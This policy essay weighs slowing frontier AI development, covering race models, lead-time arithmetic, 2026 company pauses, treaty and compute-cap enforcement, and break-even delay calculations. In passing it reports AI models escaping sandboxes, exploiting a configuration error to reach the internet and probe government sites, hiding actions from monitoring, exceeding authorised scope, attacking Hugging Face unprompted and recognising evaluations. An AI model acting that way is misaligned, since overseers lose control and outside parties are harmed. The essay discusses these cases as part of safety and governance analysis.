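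A volunteer can consent to the scan and to the work that follows, but the copy might later change its mind. If its operators restart it whenever it refuses and then reword the request, they may eventually get it to agree. The copy couldn't object to being asked again, because it wouldn't remember refusing. Any agreement would therefore have to limit restarts, and someone independent of the operators would need to keep a record of them.

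Such limits would remove some of the safety advantages that Salamon described. Operators couldn't test a copy thousands of times without its permission, or keep it permanently in its most obedient state. She recognised that moral objections might prevent such control, but thought emulation could still help. People who expected to live for a very long time might take distant risks more seriously, and copies of one person might cooperate more easily.

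There is also a case for waiting. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls the balance of risks and benefits murky and considers delaying the necessary research until people understand that balance better. The article adds that a population of uploads could be very vulnerable in war, since a few large bombs might destroy all of them. But the same neuroscience and imaging research has many other uses, most of them good, so a general delay would also hurt people who have nothing to do with emulation.

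A developer could afford to promise to pause copies of emulated people and never delete them. Each person's saved state would take up 3 to 5 petabytes, which would cost around $1 million a year to store at current cloud prices. Promising that they could go on living after their work was done would be much harder, because running them would cost as much as before until computing became cheaper.

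## Can less controlled development be held back long enough?

All the safer routes need time, and emulation and enhancement would probably need decades. The time available depends on developers who take other routes, some of whom may hurry even though they would rather be careful.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

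Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures its hostility to the other teams. A team doesn't care who wins when $e$ is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when $e$ is 1.

Suppose two fully hostile teams with $\mu=1$ don't know anybody's ability, even their own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster. But a team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to 59.5%. Its AI would then fail one time in ten, but its chance of a successful AI would still rise from 50% to 53.6%, so it cuts its safety. The other team has the same reason to cut its own safety, and then the first has a reason to cut again.

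To find where this stops, let a team reduce its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. However, with $n$ equal teams it would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

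$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}.$$

For the two hostile teams, $s$ is 0.5. The chance of disaster is therefore 50%, and each team's chance of a successful AI has fallen from 50% to 25%. Both teams would prefer that nobody had cut safety precautions, but neither can restore that situation alone.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own ability, or everyone's. With $\mu=1$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

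| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams, more hostility and more knowledge of the teams' abilities all make a disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, because it can't win otherwise. The danger falls if skill matters more than risk-taking. With two hostile teams and $\mu=2$, the three figures in the first row drop to 0%, 33% and 42%. If skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own ability, adding teams can even reduce the danger, because a reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too.

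More recent models suggest that knowledge can also be useful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and find it harder to keep going slowly when capabilities are hidden. The teams in the older model can't make a deal, so they use knowledge only to decide when to take risks. Firms that have agreed to slow down need it to check whether the other is keeping its word. Outside inspectors are therefore most useful when there is an agreement to inspect. Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing can go on forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high, so it matters a lot whether developers believe the warnings.

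In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more at first, but players who made it built up a risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. Besides any taste for risk, their opponent's choices and the fear of falling behind pushed people towards unsafe development. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer shares the risk of an AI disaster with everyone else and so may have less reason to hold back.

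The race model probably exaggerates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that precautions only slow a team down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that they can also help a company compete. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top", but concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

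Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, have a more basic objection. The two-team example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cutting safety, whatever the other does. They think real rivalries differ, since people may overestimate what the winner would gain, and a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race. In the model, everybody chooses once and nobody can calm a rival by slowing down first, whereas real developers can watch each other and respond. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) considers another remedy, a commitment by the winner to share its profits, which would make losing less bad, much as lower hostility does.

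### Lead time as a budget

When every team knows the others' abilities, the leading team in the model chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its advantage over the second team. A larger lead therefore lets it be more careful. Real companies face much the same limit, though people usually measure their leads in months.

Suppose a company is $L$ months ahead and slows to a fraction $v$ of its rival's speed. The rival catches up after

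$$t=\frac{L}{1-v}$$

months. A company with a three-month lead could stop completely for three months, work at half speed for six, or work at 90% of its rival's speed for 30. In each case it would finish three months later than it would have at full speed. It can choose how to spend the three months, but it can't get a fourth unless the rival slows down too.

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes commercial sense, but it allows the company to continue development in a close race, when extra care is most likely to be missing.

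*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, a six-week pause would use up almost half of a leader's advantage over its nearest American rival, but less than a quarter of its advantage over China. The estimate is rough, because Amodei runs one of these companies and the gap between released models may differ from the gap between unreleased ones.

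Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months is therefore also roughly how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. This gap may matter more to a safety plan than the gap between two American companies, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas a government can order a company to switch off its own model.

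America's large hardware advantage over China hasn't produced a long lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an analysis in an Anthropic policy paper that puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier partly by smuggling chips and renting American computing power in foreign data centres. They also train on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that American companies can now slow down because they have made distillation harder and Chinese rivals are falling behind.

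The same commenter gives a plausible reason why a worried company wouldn't stop. Suppose it thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it builds it quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then make things worse, but stopping could still be right if it persuaded others to stop too. If a joint halt had a 95% chance of going well (an invented figure), stopping would be better only if the chance of persuading everyone was above 57%. The obvious weakness of this reasoning is that every company can apply it to itself. If five companies each believe they are the safest, at least four of them are wrong, but all five will keep going.

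### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI was the first to pause training. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause lasted two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August.

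In September OpenAI paused training again, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the second pause in three months. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

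OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Shelving it kept one faulty product from the public but did little to hold back frontier development, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Anthropic's delay was different because no incident forced it. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable.

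| Step | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models |
| OpenAI, September | Less than two weeks | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | The public release of one model |
| Anthropic, November | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model |
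| Anthropic, waiting period | 14 days for each frontier model | Use of the new model in capabilities research |

No outsider could have forced either company to keep to any of these steps. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the delay. But the company will extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough by January, and it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

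A sceptical commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one model and would have spent the weeks of the pause on later stages anyway. Another replies that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. That is a reasonable answer to outright fraud, but it doesn't help much with the first commenter's question, because a company can honestly announce a delay that slows it down less than it seems to.

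These pauses would offset only part of the speedup in AI development. If Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks and worked at 1.9 times its old rate (METR's estimate) for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make about 1.7 times as much progress as it used to make in a year. It would have to stop for about 25 weeks to bring progress back to the old rate. The real delay affects only one stage of the work, so it slows progress less than a complete six-week stop would.

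Amodei (2026) wants much more time than that, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time, but they can learn a great deal from today's. He also sees slowing down as urgent because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July without being asked to, and he worries that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

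His essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a nonbinding open letter on the same theme. The longest of the 2026 pauses, at six weeks, is about 12% of one year. That is only a small part of what he asked for and far less than the 14 to 25 years of restraint that emulation and enhancement would need under the earlier assumptions.

### Who should set the speed?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei decide what to do about it, since his company is winning the race. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the current ranking. Chinese observers had a similar suspicion in June, when Anthropic called on the major laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that only days earlier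 the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion.

These motives are a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but they aren't evidence that the danger is imaginary. Amodei doesn't ask the public to rely on self-regulation. The legal framework he proposed on 30 November would cover only frontier companies. Diario TI reports that regulators could block a release, a training run or even internal use if the risk was unacceptable. They could also stop companies from training models beyond certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei didn't say what those levels should be.

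The framework includes a "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. If a company produces a new model every six months, a 90-day wait could lengthen each cycle by up to 50%, and Anthropic's 14 days could lengthen it by about 8%. The real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. The rule would therefore slow a company most when its newest model was much better at research than the last, which is also when the danger of runaway progress is greatest.

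OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI wants common standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

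The agreements governments have reached so far are weaker than either proposal. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no end date and covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to one of his proposals, that companies should give independent evaluators the same access as employees. That access would help outsiders find out what a company is doing, but it would not give them the power to make the company wait.

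The United States and China also agreed in September to create a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Neither country accepted any limit on what its companies may train. The hotline might still keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and the two countries could use the talks to negotiate limits later.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that even Amodei's legal proposals would have enough force. He points out that the major laboratories already test their models, and asks what would make them act on a bad result. He expects that a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without revealing much if it wanted to. He also thinks evaluators haven't received the full access they were promised, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect. He argues that Amodei should say whether he would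 support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January (Parekh, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, 2026). But Trump opposes a slowdown and could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of each house. An American law also couldn't stop a laboratory in another country.

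### How a moratorium would work

Under Article I of MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), each member country would agree not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. Nobody knows how much more progress it would take to produce a superintelligence, so members would also have to stop activities that "materially advance toward" one. Only members could own or operate the chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence without supervision.

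The focus on chips makes sense because training a frontier model takes a very large number of them and few companies can make them. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them is the most significant factor governments can control in China's effort to catch up. To enforce a moratorium, governments could use the same bottleneck by counting new chips as they left the factory and registering where they went. Inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the chips were there and check what they were running. The largest data centres would be hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city.

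Inspectors also need a rule that they can check. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, would have limited the amount of computing that goes into advanced AI. If the law allows $C$ calculations for each training run, and someone has $N$ chips that each do $f$ useful calculations a second, they reach the limit after

$$T=\frac{C}{Nf}$$

seconds. For example, an H100 chip might do about $4\times10^{14}$ useful calculations a second when it trains an AI. If the cap were $10^{25}$ calculations, which is an invented figure, 800 chips would take about a year to reach it and 9,600 would take about a month. Inspectors can therefore estimate the largest run that a data centre could have done since their last visit, even if the operators lie about what they were doing.

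Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. They are closer to what people worry about, and they wouldn't stop a large but harmless project. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained, and some models can tell when they are being evaluated. Inspectors can count chips before training starts, so a treaty between countries that don't trust each other would probably need a limit on computing power. It could add capability tests for the models it still allowed.

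Countries that stayed outside the treaty would be the hardest to deal with. MIRI's draft requires members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to stop them. These measures could include sanctions and a ban on selling them chips, and some governments might think they also include an attack on a data centre. If members disagreed about which measures were reasonable, a determined country outside the treaty might have time to finish developing advanced AI.

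Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that a group of friendly countries can't do this work alone. It recommends a United Nations process on verification, using arms control methods that can work even when rivals distrust each other. A body that countries outside the group also see as legitimate would have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. This would make China more likely to cooperate, but large international bodies take years to set up, and Amodei's fears about a swarm concern the next 6 to 12 months.

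### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Companies and governments already own many chips. The memo on brain emulation projected that the world would have computing power equal to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If inspectors missed 0.1% of it, and one group controlled everything they missed, that group would have the equivalent of 40,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of $10^{25}$ calculations in about a week.

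Whether that flaw is fatal depends on how much computing a dangerous AI would require. If it took 100 times as much as the cap allowed, the same hidden chips would need two years. The group would also need electricity, replacement parts and skilled staff who kept quiet, and a single defector could reveal the project. So even a moratorium that was evaded on a small scale could delay dangerous AI by several years. Inspectors would have more trouble if a government hid the chips, because it could also silence the staff and keep foreigners away from the site.

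Racing makes this worse even before a treaty exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race is likely to promote secrecy, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Most such programmes have far less computing power than a frontier company. Their number would matter more if dangerous AI became cheap to build.

Less controlled development could come to need very little computing, because researchers keep finding algorithms that achieve the same ability with less. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every two years. A run that needs 800 chips running for a year today would need about 140 after five years, and about six after the 14 years of restraint that emulation might need. After 25 years, one chip would be more than enough. A cap on computing would have to fall at the same rate, and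 it would eventually cover ordinary computers that people use for other things.

The real rate would probably be lower during a moratorium, since researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments. Article I of MIRI's draft would forbid research that advances towards superintelligence, which should slow progress further. But a person can work on an algorithm with a laptop or pen and paper. To enforce that part of the treaty, governments would have to watch what scientists study and publish, which would be much more intrusive than counting chips. So chip controls could plausibly support a moratorium of several years, but one of several decades would also need lasting control over research.

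A treaty that stopped large training runs but let factories keep making chips would also allow companies to stockpile chips legally. The world's supply might double every year, giving companies eight times as many chips after a three-year halt. The first models trained after the halt could then be far more capable than the last ones before it, and researchers would have no intermediate models to learn from. MIRI's draft avoids some of this danger by covering chip factories as well as training. A government that wanted a shorter pause could instead lift the limits gradually.

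### The case against holding back

Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. In his second essay, he argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Anthropic expands on the first argument in a paper on two possible futures for 2028, arguing that the countries that lead in AI will shape the rules for everyone, so democracies must keep their current advantage in computing power.

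This argument is strong against one country stopping alone for several years, but much weaker against a treaty that China had joined and inspectors could verify, or against a pause shorter than the existing lead. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is bigger than Amodei suggests, especially if China would have to advance the frontier itself instead of following. He also finds that Amodei does not explain why he believes companies can build AI safely, or how Anthropic would realise it was wrong in time to stop.

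Others accept that the danger is real but question the remedy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the case for a treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To justify the treaty, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that superintelligence would be catastrophic, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that countries must adopt it now. They argue for the last two claims far less fully than the first. A government could believe everything they say about the danger and still prefer a milder measure, such as mandatory testing, until there was clearer evidence that it wasn't working.

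Both sides appeal to history. The 2023 draft treaty borrowed from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which show that rivals can accept limits and inspections for decades. Amodei cites aviation, medicines and banking as precedents for domestic rules. Bank regulators, for example, sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Sceptics can point out that India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after 1968, and that Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention. Smugglers have also evaded existing controls on AI chips.

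The nuclear example is the closest, because bomb-makers need rare materials and large facilities, much as AI companies need chips and data centres. But nuclear weapons are easier to control. MIRI's draft points out that the nuclear treaty limits a threat that already exists, while an AI treaty would have to prevent one from ever arising, even by accident. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, which many people regard as a fairly good result, but an AI treaty would fail as soon as one country had an uncontrolled superintelligence.

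A treaty doesn't have to work forever if somebody uses the time to make AI safe. Governments also have some power over AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security and wasn't trying to slow AI down, but the order shows that a government that cares enough can restrict a leading company almost overnight, at least within its own borders.

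## Is the added safety worth the delay?

Even a delay that every government enforced would have drawbacks. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age, and a safe superintelligence might have saved most of them. Another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, could happen while people waited for AI that might have prevented it. The delay could also end in a worse race than the one it interrupted. But AI should be less likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives later, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much less likely.

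### A break-even rule

Let $p_0$ be the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if developers launched it now, and $p_1$ the chance if they launched it after a delay. Let $c$ be the share of the benefits that people lose by waiting. The delay is worthwhile if

$$(1-c)(1-p_1)>1-p_0,$$

or, put another way, if $p_0-p_1>c(1-p_1)$. If AI is already fairly safe, the risk has to fall by about as much as the delay costs. If AI is very dangerous, a smaller fall is enough, because the people who die waiting probably wouldn't have survived the AI either.

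How much harm a delay does depends on whose lives count. Suppose that only people now alive count, and that safe AI would soon end most deaths. About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), or 0.75% of the world's population. In a two-year delay, 1.5% of people now alive would die. The fast version of the enhanced-human route would need a 25-year delay, in which about 17% would die. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the people now alive would be getting older.

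If people who may never exist count as much as people who already do, these deaths are a tiny part of what is at stake. Bostrom argued this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He calculated that every year of delay in settling other star systems prevents an enormous number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so extinction would prevent far more lives than any realistic delay. He concluded that, on this assumption, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

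On this view, the main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimated this risk using figures from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. "State risks", such as asteroids and nuclear war, accumulate for as long as humanity is vulnerable to them, and total only about 0.003% a year. "Step risks" come from the arrival of a dangerous technology, and McAleese put them at about 8% over the century, excluding AI. If these risks were spread evenly, the total would be about 0.09% a year, or 0.2% for a two-year delay and 2.2% for 25 years.

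The following table shows how many percentage points a delay must take off the risk from AI to break even.

| Risk if launched now | 2 years, people now alive | 25 years, people now alive | 2 years, all generations | 25 years, all generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | Impossible | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 16.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

A small gain in safety would justify a two-year delay, whether we consider only people now alive or care equally about all generations. The two views lead to different conclusions about a 25-year delay. If the risk is 10% today, waiting 25 years would leave people now alive worse off even if it made AI perfectly safe, because more than 10% of them would die before the wait ended. Someone who cares equally about all generations would accept the same delay to reduce the risk by two percentage points.

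The rule leaves out disasters that kill only some people, outcomes worse than death, and the value of the years people live while waiting. It also assumes that AI would prevent nearly all deaths. If AI could prevent only half, the loss from delay for people now alive would be about half as large. A slow rollout of new medicines wouldn't reduce that loss in the same way, because building the AI a year later would delay the whole rollout by a year.

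### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people now alive. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have made.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People have about 40 years left to live on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. A launch would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below $1-40/1400$, or 97%. This limit is so high almost entirely because the model assumes people would live another 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

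People can also launch later, so Bostrom's next model looks for the best date. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before AI, $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch, and $r$ the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The best delay is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1},$$

or no delay at all if this comes out negative. If the risk starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth of itself each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting gains little, and very fast progress favours one because the work is soon done.

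Bostrom sets $m_0$ at 2.5% because a constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But the death rate isn't constant. Only about 0.75% of the population dies each year now, and the rate among people alive today will rise as they age. His model therefore has more than three times as many deaths as it should in the first years of a delay, when the decision to wait is most likely to be close. Here are the best delays his formula gives with each death rate.

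| Starting risk | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay, 2.5% die each year | Best delay, 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% of itself | None | None |
| 20% | 10% of itself | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% of itself | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 1% of itself | None | 26 years |
| 50% | 10% of itself | 9 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 50% of itself | 4 years | 6 years |

The right answer lies between the last two columns, and is closer to the last one when the delay is short. So even if we count only people alive today, the case for waiting several years is stronger than it appears from Bostrom's figures.

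The best delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is also sensitive to the paper's other assumptions. In the case where the best delay is eight months, it rises to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after AI is also twice as good, the best delay drops to zero, and if people are moderately averse to gambling with their lives as well, it rises to 1.1 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the original formula would give nearly 11 years.

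Bostrom's more elaborate models assume that safety progress is uneven. He expects moderate progress until somebody has a system capable of AGI, then a burst lasting weeks or months, because researchers could study that system directly and use it to help them. Progress would stay fast for perhaps another year before slowing down. In these models, it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Developers should also base the length of the pause on test results, launching sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

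The weakness of this plan is that it relies on a model in which all the danger comes at launch. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox before its release, so a much more capable system could be dangerous throughout the pause. Tests would also be less useful if the system could recognise them. Bostrom accepts that a single launch date is a simplification, but it makes hurrying towards AGI look safer than it is.

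Bostrom's reasoning also implies that people who are old, ill or poor should want AI sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Not all of them agree. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström gives his age as 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He calls accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent, and reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for it.

### Do people care only about the living?

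The main objection to Bostrom's calculation is that people now alive care about more than how long they live. Commenters on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* point out that many people want their children to be happy and humanity to continue. One compares Bostrom's starting point to advising someone who doesn't mind killing others to avoid dying. Another replies that this starting point is a sincere view of what altruism requires, because it isn't obvious that creating new happy people helps anyone.

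Bostrom answers that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered, but wants to know what it implies because it may be part of a more plausible one. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. They spend far less on nuclear waste and the climate than on services for people alive today. He is probably right, but a government that gives future people little weight can still object strongly to there being no future people. Giving even a little weight to humanity's survival would lengthen the delays in his tables.

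Several commenters raise outcomes worse than death. The people who control a superintelligence might align it with themselves and dominate everyone else permanently. Extra years of alignment research wouldn't necessarily reduce this risk, because the research could also make the AI more obedient to whoever controls it. A delay would help only if people used some of it to decide who should control the AI.

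Others question whether AI is the only way to live longer, and Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He calculates that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they would lose less from a 50-year delay than they would now from a ten-year delay. Narrow AI for medicine could therefore reduce the harm of waiting for superintelligence, although new treatments need long trials and progress against ageing has so far been slow.

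### Growth against extinction

In the first model in economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI raises consumption by 10% a year but might cause extinction in any year. Americans typically value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1% annual risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%, so in this model people should switch the AI off immediately.

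People who take the 1% risk should still stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable to them as they get richer. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their welfare, they should continue for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one in three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk of extinction in total.

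Longer lives change this result far more than greater wealth does. In a second model, people decide whether to accept a one-time risk of extinction in return for 10% growth. With the more cautious attitude to consumption, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite wealth would raise this limit only to about 7%. But if AI also halved the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the limit would be 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value in the model the way extra consumption does.

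One of Jones's results seems to contradict Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, mostly because Jones's model doesn't allow for delay. When he gives the future much more weight, the tolerable risk rises above 90% if AI halves the death rate, because longer lives add to the population in every later generation. In his model, people can have those longer lives only if they take the risk now, whereas Bostrom assumes that humanity can have nearly the same future a little later. Jones's limits on tolerable risk apply when waiting can't reduce the risk, and he says it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further.

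*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 fixed a coding error and found cases in which some pause was best.

### How fast would the risk fall?

The benefit of waiting is the weakest part of all these calculations, because nobody has measured how much a year of delay reduces the risk. McAleese guessed in 2022 that an AI built then would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment work would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Together, these guesses imply that alignment would take about 50 years to solve.

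If he is right, delay is easily worthwhile. At a 50% risk, each year of delay has to lower the risk by only about 0.4 percentage points to break even for people now alive, or 0.05 points if all generations count. McAleese considers an estimate within a factor of ten good enough. That is precise enough for comparing AI with asteroids, but not for deciding whether to wait. If a year of delay lowered the risk by only 0.1 points, waiting would still make sense for the sake of future generations, but it would be a mistake for people now alive.

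How much a delay reduces the risk also depends on what people do with the time. If a law stopped the training of new models, and the companies cut their safety teams because they had nothing to sell, people would bear all the drawbacks of the delay and gain almost no safety. Even a well-funded pause might achieve little if Yudkowsky is right that the field can't recognise good alignment work.

People lose the least by delaying AI when it is almost certain to kill everyone. If AI had a 99% chance of killing everyone and safety work never reduced that risk, never launching it would be best under Bostrom's simplest model. A 1% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 14 years on average, less than the roughly 40 years people have left without AI.

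Using a separate model, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of its scenarios, even when the model gives no weight to future generations. Jones values a life at the $10 million that US agencies typically spend to save one. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

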